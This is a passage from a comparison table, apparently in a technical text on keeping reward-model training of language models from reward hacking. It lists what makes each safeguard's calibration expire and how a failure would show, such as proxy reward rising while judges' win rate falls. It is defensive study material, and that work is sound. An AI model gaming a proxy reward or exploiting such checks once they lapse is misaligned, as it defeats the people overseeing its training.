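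| What makes the calibration expire | A new reward model, reference policy, task mix or optimization method | Any of these, or further training that changes the answers within a class | Any update to the policy, reward model or ensemble |
| How a failure would show | Judges' win rate falls while the proxy reward rises | One class gets worse or becomes much more common, while the overall average may hold steady | Fresh ratings exceed the margin too often, while the ensemble itself may show no disagreement |
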